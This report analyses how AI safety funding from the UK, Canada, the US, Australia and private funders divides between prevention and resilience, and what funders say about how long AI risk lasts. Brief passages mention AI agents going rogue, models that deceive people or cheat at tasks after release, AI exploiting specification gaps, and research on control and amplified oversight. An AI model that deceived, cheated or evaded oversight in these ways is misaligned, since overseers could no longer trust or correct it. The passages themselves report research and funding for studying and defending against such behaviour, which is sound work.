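The British government's largest promises for AI-related resilience are for programmes outside the institute. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced four security programmes worth £415 million in total.

| Programme | Amount (£m) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Resilience |
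| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | 120 | Mostly prevention |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Resilience |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Resilience |

The biosecurity money is split between £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures. The vulnerability centre will use AI to find security flaws in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. The Cyber Shield will develop AI agents for defence, and includes a £25 million fund for British companies working on AI and cybersecurity. All of this counts as resilience under the sorting rule.

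These three programmes total £295 million, more than 70 times the first phase of the systemic grants and about 11 times the Alignment Project. Resilience receives 71% of the Budget package but only about an eighth of the money in the institute's two grant programmes, so those programmes alone understate its place in British priorities.

The Budget figures are promises, however, and the Treasury did not specify in its announcement how many years most of the money will cover. The £120 million for the institute is twice its planned annual budget, but spread over four years it would raise that budget by only half. Some of it may pay for resilience research, since the Treasury specified only that it will fund testing, research and technical standards.

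It is debatable how much of the biosecurity money is a response to AI, as it is with Coefficient Giving's spending in this field. Even the new laboratory would be useful if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon. But the Treasury partly justifies the package by citing "emerging AI-enabled threats", which is a reason to count it as AI-labelled. Excluding the £65 million for disease monitoring and countermeasures would reduce the resilience share to 66%, and excluding the whole biosecurity initiative would reduce it to 52%.

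Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports two further sums. One is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit's work could involve controlling the agents or helping their victims, so its funding is unassigned. Including it in the total would reduce the resilience share from 71% to 65%. The other sum is £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, which may overlap with the £130 million for the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield. Adding the £154 million to the total could count most of it twice.

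Recent security incidents may help explain why the government put so much into defence. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that concern had grown in the preceding months after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in incidents during testing. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury announced its plans two days later, so it had probably settled most of them before the shutdown.

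The government has also promised the AI Economics Institute another £23 million over three years to study how AI affects jobs, productivity and living standards. Any of this money that helps workers cope with AI belongs on the separate line for help for workers.

Two other public funding sources are too unclear to include. One is a £100 million competition for British AI companies, which includes a challenge on the security of AI agents but, according to the UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, also covers work unrelated to AI risk. The other is ARIA, which funds ambitious research and has programmes on AI safety. DSIT gives ARIA's total budget as £184 million in 2025/26 and £1.22 billion over the following four years, without a separate figure for AI safety. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so some of its AI safety spending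 is probably already included in the £27 million.

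## Other governments, and resilience budgets that do not mention AI

Canada, the United States and Australia all spend much less on their AI safety institutes than Britain does. Most of the institutes' spending either goes to prevention or can't be classified as prevention or resilience. The same governments spend far more on ordinary cyber defence, which also protects people from attackers who use AI. Counting that money would change the resilience total more than anything the institutes do.

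### Canada

Canada's AI Safety Institute has an initial budget of C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Through the institute, the government awarded C$27 million to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, for an independent research programme (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026). If that comes out of the C$50 million, CIFAR has just over half the budget, and the remaining C$23 million is unassigned because there is no breakdown.

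CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten of them, which were one-year grants of C$100,000 each. The other C$1.4 million probably went to two research networks that CIFAR launched in November, one on synthetic evidence in the legal system and the other on linguistic inequality. Judging by its title, the first is resilience, because a court that can recognise a faked recording is safer whichever model produced it. The second could involve changing models or helping the people they serve badly, so it is not assigned to either category.

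Davidson describes three projects from 2025 in more detail, and they don't all belong in the same category:

- CIPHER is building an AI system, with people overseeing it, that helps civil society groups detect and counter disinformation campaigns. This is resilience.
- The Vector Institute tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models, which is prevention.
- Mila, a research institute in Montreal, is studying companion chatbots and creating safeguards for vulnerable users. This is prevention if the safeguards are part of the chatbot.

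*Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme's directors planned to begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That choice doesn't necessarily favour resilience, because the usual remedy for some current harms, such as biased output, is to change the model.

By February 2026 CIFAR was also paying for alignment research, which is prevention. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports a C$1 million contribution to the British-led Alignment Project, with four Canadian teams receiving C$165,000 each for a year. One team will examine whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to deceive people or cheat at its tasks after release. Another will estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary testing to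 reveal. The four grants total C$660,000, so the rest of the C$1 million is presumably for extensions or other support. Some of the C$1 million may already be counted in the Alignment Project's £27 million, since Canada's institute was one of the original backers.

### The United States

The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which received $55 million for AI in the 2026 financial year. The centre's share was $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. IFP, a think tank that also wants a larger centre, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million a year by including a separate government loan of $10 million over two years.

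The Trump administration asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million. The difference seems to come from $947,000 of adjustments to NIST's existing AI budget, which the committee does not count as part of the centre's expansion.

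The extra money would mainly pay for evaluations of American and foreign models, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. These evaluations count as prevention under the sorting rule. But Gates and Szakal also say that the expansion should speed up AI innovation and help American AI spread abroad. Work towards those goals is industrial policy, and there is no separate figure for it.

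A larger centre might do more for resilience. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. This includes helping to set up a network through which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks, so that others could fix the same weaknesses. IFP expects that a centre with $26 million, close to the 2027 request, would have little to do with the network. The administration wrote that request before Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at cyberattacks, so it was out of date within months.

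In November 2026 the centre was still receiving $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The lack of publication makes it harder to count the evaluations as resilience, since a hospital can't use results it never sees, although officials may still share some privately.

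A bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Republicans hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met in January 2027. Even if it became law, Congress would normally have to approve the money separately.

The National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, pays for some AI safety work. The administration proposed to cut the foundation's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027, according to the House Science Committee. A cut that large would probably affect AI safety researchers, but without a figure for their grants, we can't tell how the loss would split between prevention and resilience.

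### Australia

Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*, with only A$3.5 million for the financial year in which AAP was writing. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* and ADM+S, an Australian research centre, give slightly lower totals of A$29.8 million and A$29.4 million respectively.

The sum is easier to measure than to divide between prevention and resilience. ADM+S reports that the institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on harms that already affect Australians, especially marginalised people, as well as on the risks of frontier models. Advice for people targeted by scammers would count as resilience, and tests of frontier models would count as prevention. There is no breakdown between the two, so the whole budget is counted as unassigned.

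| AI-labelled programme | Amount | Period | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's institute, excluding CIFAR | C$23m | Five years | Unassigned |
| CIFAR research programme | C$27m | Not specified | Mixed |
| US centre, enacted | $10m | 2026 | Mostly prevention |
| US centre, requested | $27m–28m | 2027 | Mostly prevention |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9m | Four years | Unassigned |

In the first row, CIFAR's money is assumed to come out of the C$50 million. These amounts leave out the European Union's AI Office and research programmes, as well as every Asian institute, so they are not a total for governments outside Britain.

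### Defence budgets with no AI label

A single item in an ordinary government budget can be much larger than an AI safety institute's entire budget. Australia's 2026–27 budget includes A$160.4 million to improve cybersecurity at Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, according to Mallesons' *Federal Budget 2026-27*. Even if that covers four years, it is more than five times the AI Safety Institute's four-year budget. Another A$654.3 million over four years is for keeping the government's digital identity system secure.

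In the United States, a proposed cut to cyber defence is at least 38 times the AI centre's annual budget. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns utilities, companies and state governments about cyber threats and helps them respond. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the 2027 budget proposal would cut $385 million and about 867 posts from the agency. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* and Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, put the cut at about $700 million, perhaps because they use a different baseline. Even the lower figure is about 23 times the increase that the administration requested for the centre.

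CISA's workforce had already fallen from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA has since added more than 200 people to its most important roles and expects to add another 400 in the coming months. The budget proposal is therefore an unreliable guide to how large CISA will be in 2027. CISA has also started a programme to help infrastructure operators keep essential services running during major disruptions.

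Biological preparedness raises the same problem. Britain's October 2026 Budget includes £65 million for disease monitoring and medical countermeasures, about 16 times the first phase of the country's systemic AI safety grants. The American budget request for 2027 would cut NIST's biotechnology spending by a third, to $38 million, while raising its AI spending. But NIST works on measurement and standards, so the cut is only weak evidence about preparedness for an outbreak.

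### Whether general defences should count

The best reason to count these budgets is that they buy protection against AI-enabled attacks, whatever governments intended them for. In July 2026, CISA identified a threat to American water systems and briefed the people who could act on it. A water company that closes a security hole after such a warning is safer whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

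Gandhi and colleagues measure a country's capacity to cope with AI risks mainly by its general defences. Their suggested indicators include how quickly organisations install security updates and how many cybersecurity professionals a country has. For Australia, they identified better cybersecurity practice across government as one improvement. The Services Australia money appears to pay for that, so it presumably adds at least something to resilience to AI.

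On the other hand, a welfare agency would need to protect its records from hackers even if nobody had developed modern AI. Counting its whole cybersecurity budget as a response to AI would credit governments with a decision they never made. It would also make the split between prevention and resilience almost meaningless as a measure of Australian AI policy. Even if all of the Australian institute's A$29.9 million went to work on AI models, a generous assumption for prevention, adding the Services Australia money would make resilience 84% of the total. Adding the digital identity money as well would bring it to 96%.

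General defences may also be too slow for the threats AI adds. IFP notes that CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, although the model was a large advance in the ability to carry out autonomous cyberattacks. An agency that can't test such a model will find it harder to warn a water company what to expect. In biosecurity, a stockpile of vaccines against known diseases might not help against a pathogen designed with AI, though spare hospital beds would help with both.

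A defence can become better suited to AI threats even if its budget doesn't mention AI. The US government now requires federal agencies to fix certain especially dangerous software flaws within three days, according to IBTimes UK. A shorter deadline, whatever the reason for it, helps against attackers who use AI to find flaws. More money doesn't guarantee such improvements, as Michael LoSapio, the nominee for CISA director, told senators when they asked whether he would seek a larger budget. He promised to look for gaps first.

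### Counting only increases that governments attribute to AI

A reasonable compromise is to count an increase in a general budget as AI-labelled resilience only when the government itself gives AI as a reason for it. The existing budget would not count, because the government had other reasons for funding it. The increase would have to be new money, since a department could otherwise put "AI" in the title of an old programme and appear to have started responding to AI.

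The Services Australia programme is new money for cyber defence, but Mallesons does not link it to AI, so on that evidence it adds nothing to the AI-labelled total. If the official budget papers listed AI-enabled attacks as one of the reasons for the programme, up to A$160.4 million would count. Australia's apparent spending on resilience to AI could therefore be either zero or five times its spending on its AI institute, depending on how the programme is described.

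The British biosecurity money passes the test more easily, because the Treasury cited AI-enabled threats as part of its justification for the wider security package. It did not say how much of the increase was due to AI. When a government gives several reasons for an increase, the full amount is best treated as an upper limit on AI-related spending, and the amount for programmes with AI as their main reason as a lower limit.

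The CISA proposal shows a more serious weakness in the rule. The White House accused the agency of taking part in censorship and said the cuts would remove duplicate programmes and return it to its core work. None of this is about AI, so the cut would not reduce AI-labelled resilience spending. If the government cut $385 million from CISA and added a hypothetical $50 million programme against AI-enabled hacking, the rule would record a $50 million increase, although total cyber defence spending had fallen by $335 million.

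Subtracting the cut from the AI-labelled total would also be a mistake, because most of that money was never a response to AI. Changes in general defence budgets are better reported on a separate line, whatever the stated reason for them. For the United States in 2027, that line would show a proposed cut of $385 million to $700 million in cyber defence, next to a requested increase of about $17 million for evaluating AI models.

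The rule also has to specify whose reasons count. At LoSapio's hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin argued that AI was giving attackers new tools and that CISA needed enough money to respond. She was criticizing the administration's proposed budget, so her argument doesn't make that budget AI-labelled spending. If Congress gave CISA more money and cited AI in the law or its accompanying report, the increase would count, because Congress decides the final budget.

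The size of an increase depends on the baseline. The $27 million requested for the US centre is $17 million more than the $10 million in the House letter, but only $12 million more than IFP's estimate of $15 million, which includes the loan. The same problem could arise for a resilience programme with temporary funding. Comparing its new budget with everything it received the year before, including loans and one-off payments, would avoid mistaking a change in funding source for growth.

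## The combined split and its margin of error

No published total for AI safety funding seems to separate prevention from resilience. The fullest list of private funders is Manifund's bulletin, which gives each funder's AI safety donations for 2025 and an estimate for 2026. The rows in the 1 November 2026 edition add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the total in 2025 and 54% in 2026.

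The bulletin has no column for resilience, and it leaves out most biosecurity money because it covers only grants for AI safety. The closest entry is the row for the OpenAI Foundation, which lists nothing in 2025 and $250 million in 2026, or 13% of that year's private funding. Not all of this counts as resilience, because the foundation's AI resilience programme also pays for work on model safety. If between a third and nine-tenths of the money is for resilience, the share is between 4.5% and 12%.

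Much of the 2026 column is guesswork, as Manifund acknowledges. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is nearly twice the $130 million in grants that the foundation has mentioned. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare. The bulletin lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, while another Manifund database lists $25 million for the same year. Funders can also be wrong when they forecast their own giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, then recommended $63 million.

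Money counted twice matters less. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is also paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and about $5 million of the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund grants together. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, is spending up to $2.8 million there too. Even if all of this were counted in two rows, along with everything BlueDot gives away and the $2.8 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given through Manifund, the overlap would be only about $50 million, less than 3% of the total.

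### Two figures for Coefficient Giving

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, but Coefficient Giving reports $351 million. Manifund got the higher figure by adding up two public grant lists, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so the $85.0 million may include grants that have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's own figure covers only its AI work.

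The $351 million also exceeds the total of the AI fund's public list, so some of it must come from the other fund, unpublished grants or grants with a different date. The lists keep changing. Over two weeks in autumn 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving had redated or reclassified some grants.

### Other overviews

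Older totals are even harder to compare. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates $111.2 million for 2024, including $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has since reported $46 million for technical research and $168 million for its wider AI work for 2024. McAleese deliberately left out jobs, privacy and disinformation, so his total excludes much of what would count as resilience.

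In August 2026, Manifund's *Announcing Trace* introduced a database that lets users break grants down by cause. By November, the database covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. It doesn't appear to have a category for resilience, and Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have made mistakes. The database lists individual grants for only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving, and the rest is a lump sum with no usable label.

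Founders Pledge distinguishes prevention from resilience, with "response" as a third category between them. It says a large proportion of funding goes to prevention but gives no figures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives funding figures for resilience but none for prevention. It lists the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge, up to £4 million in British seed grants, and $50 million from OpenAI for causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity. It compares these sums with private investment in generative AI, which was $33.9 billion in 2024. Adding them up would also not give a reliable total for resilience, because the $25 billion includes medical research.

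### The figures in one table

The table combines the main AI-related sums from private funders and governments, including biosecurity funding. The figures in the resilience column are upper limits because some of the biosecurity money and some of the British grants pay for work on AI systems.

| Funder or programme | Period and stage | Prevention | Resilience, at most | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
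| Coefficient Giving | 2025, commitments | $157m | $65m | $194m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025, recommendations | Up to $29.4m | $2.7m | $2.1m |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | June 2026, grants being finalised | – | – | $130m |
| OpenAI Foundation, jobs | 2026, initial commitment | – | $250m, for workers | – |
| UK institute, alignment and systemic grants | 2025–26, awards | £27m, with partners' money | £4m | – |
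| UK institute, Challenge Fund | 2025, size of fund | – | – | £5m |
| UK Budget | October 2026, promises | £120m, mostly | £295m | £40m |
| US centre | 2026, budget | $10m, mostly | – | – |
| CIFAR, Canada | 2025, awards | – | – | C$2.4m |
| Australia's institute | Four-year budget | – | – | A$29.9m |

Even after converting the currencies, adding up the columns wouldn't give a meaningful total, because the amounts are from stages that are too different. For example, according to Manifund, Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. Counting announcements instead of payments would therefore make the foundation's giving about four times as large.

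Only Coefficient Giving and SFF have figures for the same year, in the same currency and at similar stages. Together they gave about $380 million to AI work in 2025 and $68 million to biosecurity and other catastrophic risks. If all the AI work was prevention, resilience received at most 15% of the $448 million total.

That 15% changes little whichever overview is right. Using Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving would lower it to 13%. Keeping the $351 million figure but adding the bulletin's other funders, which gave about $122 million in 2025, would lower it to 12% if none of their money went to resilience.

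### Three versions of the split

Which budgets are counted has a much larger effect. The table starts with the two funders' AI budgets, then adds their spending on biosecurity and other catastrophic risks, and finally some general public defence. The last column shows what would happen if an invented share, one quarter, of Coefficient Giving's $194 million in unassigned money went to resilience.

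| Budgets counted | Resilience ($m) | Total ($m) | Resilience share | Share with a quarter of the unassigned money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI budgets only | None identified | 380 | 0% | 13% |
| Plus private biosecurity and other catastrophic risks | 68 | 448 | 15% | 26% |
| Plus $385m of US cyber defence | 453 | 833 | 54% | 60% |

The zero slightly understates Coefficient Giving's resilience funding, since counting even a third of its biosecurity money as AI-labelled resilience would raise the share to about 5%. The AI budgets may also include some resilience spending that the totals don't show.

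With private biosecurity included, prevention still receives most of the money unless the unassigned portion is very different from what Coefficient Giving's description suggests. Resilience would receive more than half of the $448 million only if over 80% of the unassigned money went to it.

Counting general public defence as resilience reverses the result. There is no reliable total for this spending, but the budget of one American agency is enough to change which share is larger. The White House proposed to cut at least $385 million from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, in 2027, so CISA must have had at least that much to spend. The bottom row adds only this minimum. It combines private giving in 2025 with a later public budget, but matching the years would hardly raise prevention's share, since CISA's full budget is larger than the proposed cut. Adding hospitals, vaccine stockpiles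 or other countries' cyber agencies would raise the resilience share further, and there is no obvious limit to what could be included.

Prevention has no comparable general budget to add, so the way the widest count is defined almost guarantees that it favours resilience. That is a good reason not to treat the 54% as a measure of how anyone responds to AI.

### How 2026 may differ

Resilience's share of AI-labelled money is probably no longer zero, because the OpenAI Foundation has started its resilience programme. If $43 million to $117 million of the programme's $130 million is for resilience, the share is 4% to 10% of the foundation's grants and Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion combined. Including the foundation's $250 million for jobs as resilience money would raise the range to between 21% and 27%. These figures are rough because they combine a forecast for a full year with grants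 that the foundation was still finalising in June.

Even AI-labelled money doesn't always go mainly to prevention. In the British Budget of October 2026, resilience received 71% of the money for the four security programmes. A count of governments' AI-labelled promises could therefore easily favour resilience, even though private AI grants go mostly to prevention.

### Company spending and investments

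None of the three versions includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this at about $32 million a year for four companies in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the number of safety staff by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The companies are much larger now, so the estimate shows only that grant lists leave out a large amount of prevention spending.

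Companies also make large commitments in kind. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. Most of this is probably prevention. OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment to cyber defenders is resilience. Counting Daybreak but not the companies' safety teams would exaggerate resilience's share, but nobody has published the figures needed to count both fairly.

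Some philanthropic money is also hard to recognise as AI spending. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in AI policy. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A database that sorts grants by recipient could record the investments as spending on malaria, even though the cash went to AI or biosecurity companies.

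### What holds in every version

Prevention work outside the AI companies depends on a few private donors, especially Coefficient Giving, whichever defence budgets are counted as resilience. If Coefficient Giving stopped its AI grants, much of the independent work on alignment would lose its funding, while power grid operators and hospitals would still have other reasons to defend themselves.

In every version, the two private funders also add little to general defences. Their $68 million for biosecurity and other catastrophic risks is less than a fifth of the smallest estimate of the proposed CISA cut. A decision about one agency's ordinary budget can therefore change society's defences more than either funder's whole biosecurity programme does.

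The claim that most money goes to prevention is true of the two private funders in 2025, and Founders Pledge was writing for philanthropists when it made a similar claim. But it does not hold for the British Budget package, or for any count that includes even a modest part of general public defence. No single percentage, including the 15%, holds for every count.

### Disclosures that would help most

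Three disclosures would narrow the range more than any further work on the existing grant lists:

1. Governments could state how much of each increase in cyber, health and emergency budgets is a response to AI. At present an analyst can count all of a general budget or none of it, and that choice alone moves the resilience share from 15% to 54% or more.
2. Coefficient Giving could divide the unassigned $194 million between prevention, resilience and general field-building. Depending on the answer, resilience's share of the two funders' 2025 money could be anything from 15% to 58%. A similar breakdown of the biosecurity budget would show how far below 15% the share might fall.
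3. The OpenAI Foundation could publish its AI resilience grants, with amounts and purposes. This would show how much goes to model safety and how much to defences outside it. By 1 November 2026 it still hadn't published a list.

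## What funders say about how long AI risk will last

Better disclosure of how funders divide their money wouldn't explain why they divide it that way. One possible reason is a view about how long AI risk will last, but hardly any funder has clearly stated one. Funders write far more about when very capable AI will arrive and how quickly they need to act, and readers can easily mistake either for a view about duration.

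### Arrival, urgency and duration

Suppose two foundations both expect AI to outperform most professionals by 2029 and want to spend most of their money before then. One thinks researchers will solve alignment by 2032 and that this will end the danger. The other thinks people will have to guard against dangerous AI for as long as anyone can build it. The two could publish identical statements about when advanced AI will arrive and how urgently to spend, despite disagreeing about how long the danger will last.

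The urgency of funding AI safety depends on more than how soon the danger will arrive. Coefficient Giving thinks money that organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, partly because they need time to hire and plan. This reason applies equally whether the danger lasts ten years or never ends.

A funder counts as having a view about duration only if it says whether the danger will end, or what would end it. It doesn't have to give a date. Writing that the danger will be over once someone can align superhuman AI would count, and so would writing that it will never be over. Writing that we have five years to get this right wouldn't count, because that could mean either that the danger will have passed by then or that it will be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

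Statements about permanent work are harder to judge. They usually imply a permanent danger, just as a city keeps a fire brigade because fires keep breaking out, but an organisation can also outlive the problem its founders wanted to solve. Lasting harm doesn't imply lasting danger, since an engineered pandemic could damage a society for a century even if nobody could ever cause another one.

### The OpenAI Foundation

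In his June 2026 essay for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba calls resilience "a permanent discipline". The phrase describes the work, but his historical comparisons suggest he thinks the risk is permanent too. Cities still need hydrants, building codes and fire departments because fire can still burn them down. Electricity, he writes, is now safe enough for a child to flip a switch, but it stays safe only because electricians still follow codes and fit circuit breakers.

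The most natural reading of Zaremba's essay is that AI will be very dangerous while society builds its defences, and much less dangerous afterwards for as long as people maintain them. Zaremba expects society to build them quickly, writing that fire resilience took millennia and electricity resilience took decades, while AI resilience is evolving "in a matter of years". On this reading AI risk is something to manage indefinitely, so the essay passes the test, but only by implication, because Zaremba never states outright that the danger has no end.

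Zaremba's interview with Heath leaves it unclear whether he thinks AI risk will end. Heath reports that Zaremba is using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the campaign against smallpox, as a guidebook. Smallpox was eradicated, and countries then stopped routine vaccination against it. But Zaremba seems to want lessons in running an enormous philanthropic campaign, so his choice of book is weak evidence that he thinks AI risk could end too. His remark to Heath that "we need to be resilient to the outcomes" fits better with the view that the danger is permanent.

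Funders' views on how long the risk will last don't determine where the money goes. Zaremba writes that the foundation chose its four areas because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". That reason is consistent with believing the danger is permanent, since a funder can still begin with its most pressing forms. But the foundation could have chosen the same four areas for the same reason if it had expected the danger to be over in ten years.

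Even if AI risk is permanent, that alone doesn't determine how the money should be divided, and Zaremba's essay gives no further argument connecting the two. He could argue, for example, that defences need upkeep forever, so the foundation should keep part of its $25 billion as an endowment to pay for it. His case against relying on alignment alone doesn't depend on permanence either, since alignment could be insufficient even if the danger lasted only a decade.

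### Coefficient Giving

In September 2026, the head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving wrote that transformative AI "may arrive soon" and that many experts now think it could come within a few years. The reasons included rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and AI companies' growing revenue. In his March letter, the chief executive had admitted that people who expected transformative AI to arrive early had made much better predictions than he had.

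This view has changed how Coefficient Giving organises its work. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years. According to the Coefficient Giving hiring page, the team starts projects that other teams don't cover well enough and that would be especially important if AI arrived soon. The other AI teams each work on a theme and hedge across different arrival dates. None of these texts gives a budget for Zabel's team, and the September post describes most of its work as "worth doing even under long timelines". So Coefficient Giving has created a team because of this forecast, but it may not have moved much money between causes.

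Coefficient Giving has written less about the period after transformative AI arrives. According to the chief executive's letter, three long-serving staff who worked on big-picture AI strategy left in 2025. Coefficient Giving was sorry to lose them but glad that other organisations, such as Forethought and METR, could now do high-level work "preparing for a world with transformative AI". It supports some of that work, and was considering rebuilding its own research team because it is hard to turn a theoretical paper into a funding plan. Its call for projects on global health and wellbeing also covers AI's effects on poorer countries after transformative AI arrives. Coefficient Giving does not state in the letter or the call whether the danger would end.

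In an advert for researchers, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, Coefficient Giving wrote that "we may have only a few remaining years to make a difference". This refers to how long a funder can be useful, and the danger could easily last longer. Those years could run out because the danger had passed, but also because a catastrophe had happened or because companies and governments had made decisions that donors could no longer influence.

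Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that the organization has no "single theory of change" for making AI go well, and that it funds a range of work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". A funder with this approach may not need a view on how long AI risk will last, because it would look for projects that are worthwhile whether the danger is brief or permanent.

### Britain's two grant programmes

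In its 2024 call for research on systemic AI safety, the AI Security Institute said it wanted to be ready for continued rapid progress in AI and much wider adoption "in the next 2-5 years". This is a forecast of how soon schools, hospitals and banks will use more AI, but they could be at risk for much longer. A hospital that starts to rely on AI diagnoses in 2028 may be more vulnerable in 2040, when fewer of its doctors remember how to work without them.

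The institute also described the programme's purpose as protecting society "during the rapid advancement and adoption of AI technologies". It didn't claim that society would be safe once adoption slowed, though "during" might suggest a temporary danger, since adoption can't stay rapid for ever. *AI Safety Grants now open for applications* (2024), an official notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists "long-term solutions" among the programme's aims. Such solutions would be useful against either a permanent danger or one that lasted 20 years.

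The forecast probably influenced the choice of research topics, since the goal given in the notice is to protect areas where AI may come into use within two to five years. Neither the call nor the notice links the forecast to the size of the programme's budget.

The Alignment Project's website is ambiguous about whether AI risk will end. The UK AI Security Institute calls solving alignment "a critical generational challenge", which suggests an end, since a solved problem is normally over. But it also wants AI to "remain under human control at every step", which could mean that people must keep supervising AI however well it is aligned. When it announced the first 60 grants, the institute warned that methods that work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". That is a good reason to continue research while models improve, but it doesn't show whether the research could ever stop.

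The AI Security Institute funds research on both control and alignment through the project. Complete success at alignment might make control unnecessary, which would be one way for the danger of misaligned AI to end. The institute doesn't say whether it expects this to happen.

The British government made a bolder claim when the project began in 2025, saying that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Removing that barrier would lead more people to use AI, but it would not by itself end the danger, because a criminal can still misuse an AI system that does exactly what he asks.

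In a talk at the project's conference in October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, came closer to saying how long the risk will last. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, a write-up mainly by Edmund Lau, describes two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", a capable AI system will find and exploit any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant. One weakness could be fatal, and partial solutions create a false sense of security. In "Basinland", alignment is still hard, but if developers can get a model close enough to good behaviour, automated methods and other AI systems can correct the remaining problems.

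Irving doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth. But he argues that monitoring and incident response would matter even in Basinland, because it is "not safe, only non-adversarial". In his view, then, a working method of alignment would not end the danger by itself. He doesn't say whether anything else could. This is one scientist's opinion, and the project's other backers may disagree.

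Irving is uncertain how hard alignment is, and he uses that uncertainty to choose research. He favours techniques that would help whether alignment turns out to be hard or easy, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But how hard alignment is and how long the risk will last are separate questions, since even a very hard problem might have a permanent solution.

### Schmidt Sciences

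Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, comes close to calling for permanent oversight. Its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI discusses what to do when AI systems outperform the people who supervise them. One approach is amplified oversight, which gives the weaker supervisor help. For example, two models might debate a question in front of the supervisor, or the supervisor might split a task into parts small enough to check. Schmidt Sciences writes that, for AI systems already in use, these methods must "scale indefinitely as the capability gap grows".

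"Indefinitely" refers to the size of the gap between AI and its supervisors, not to a number of years. But if the gap keeps growing and oversight has to keep up, the requirement implies that oversight must last at least as long as AI keeps improving.

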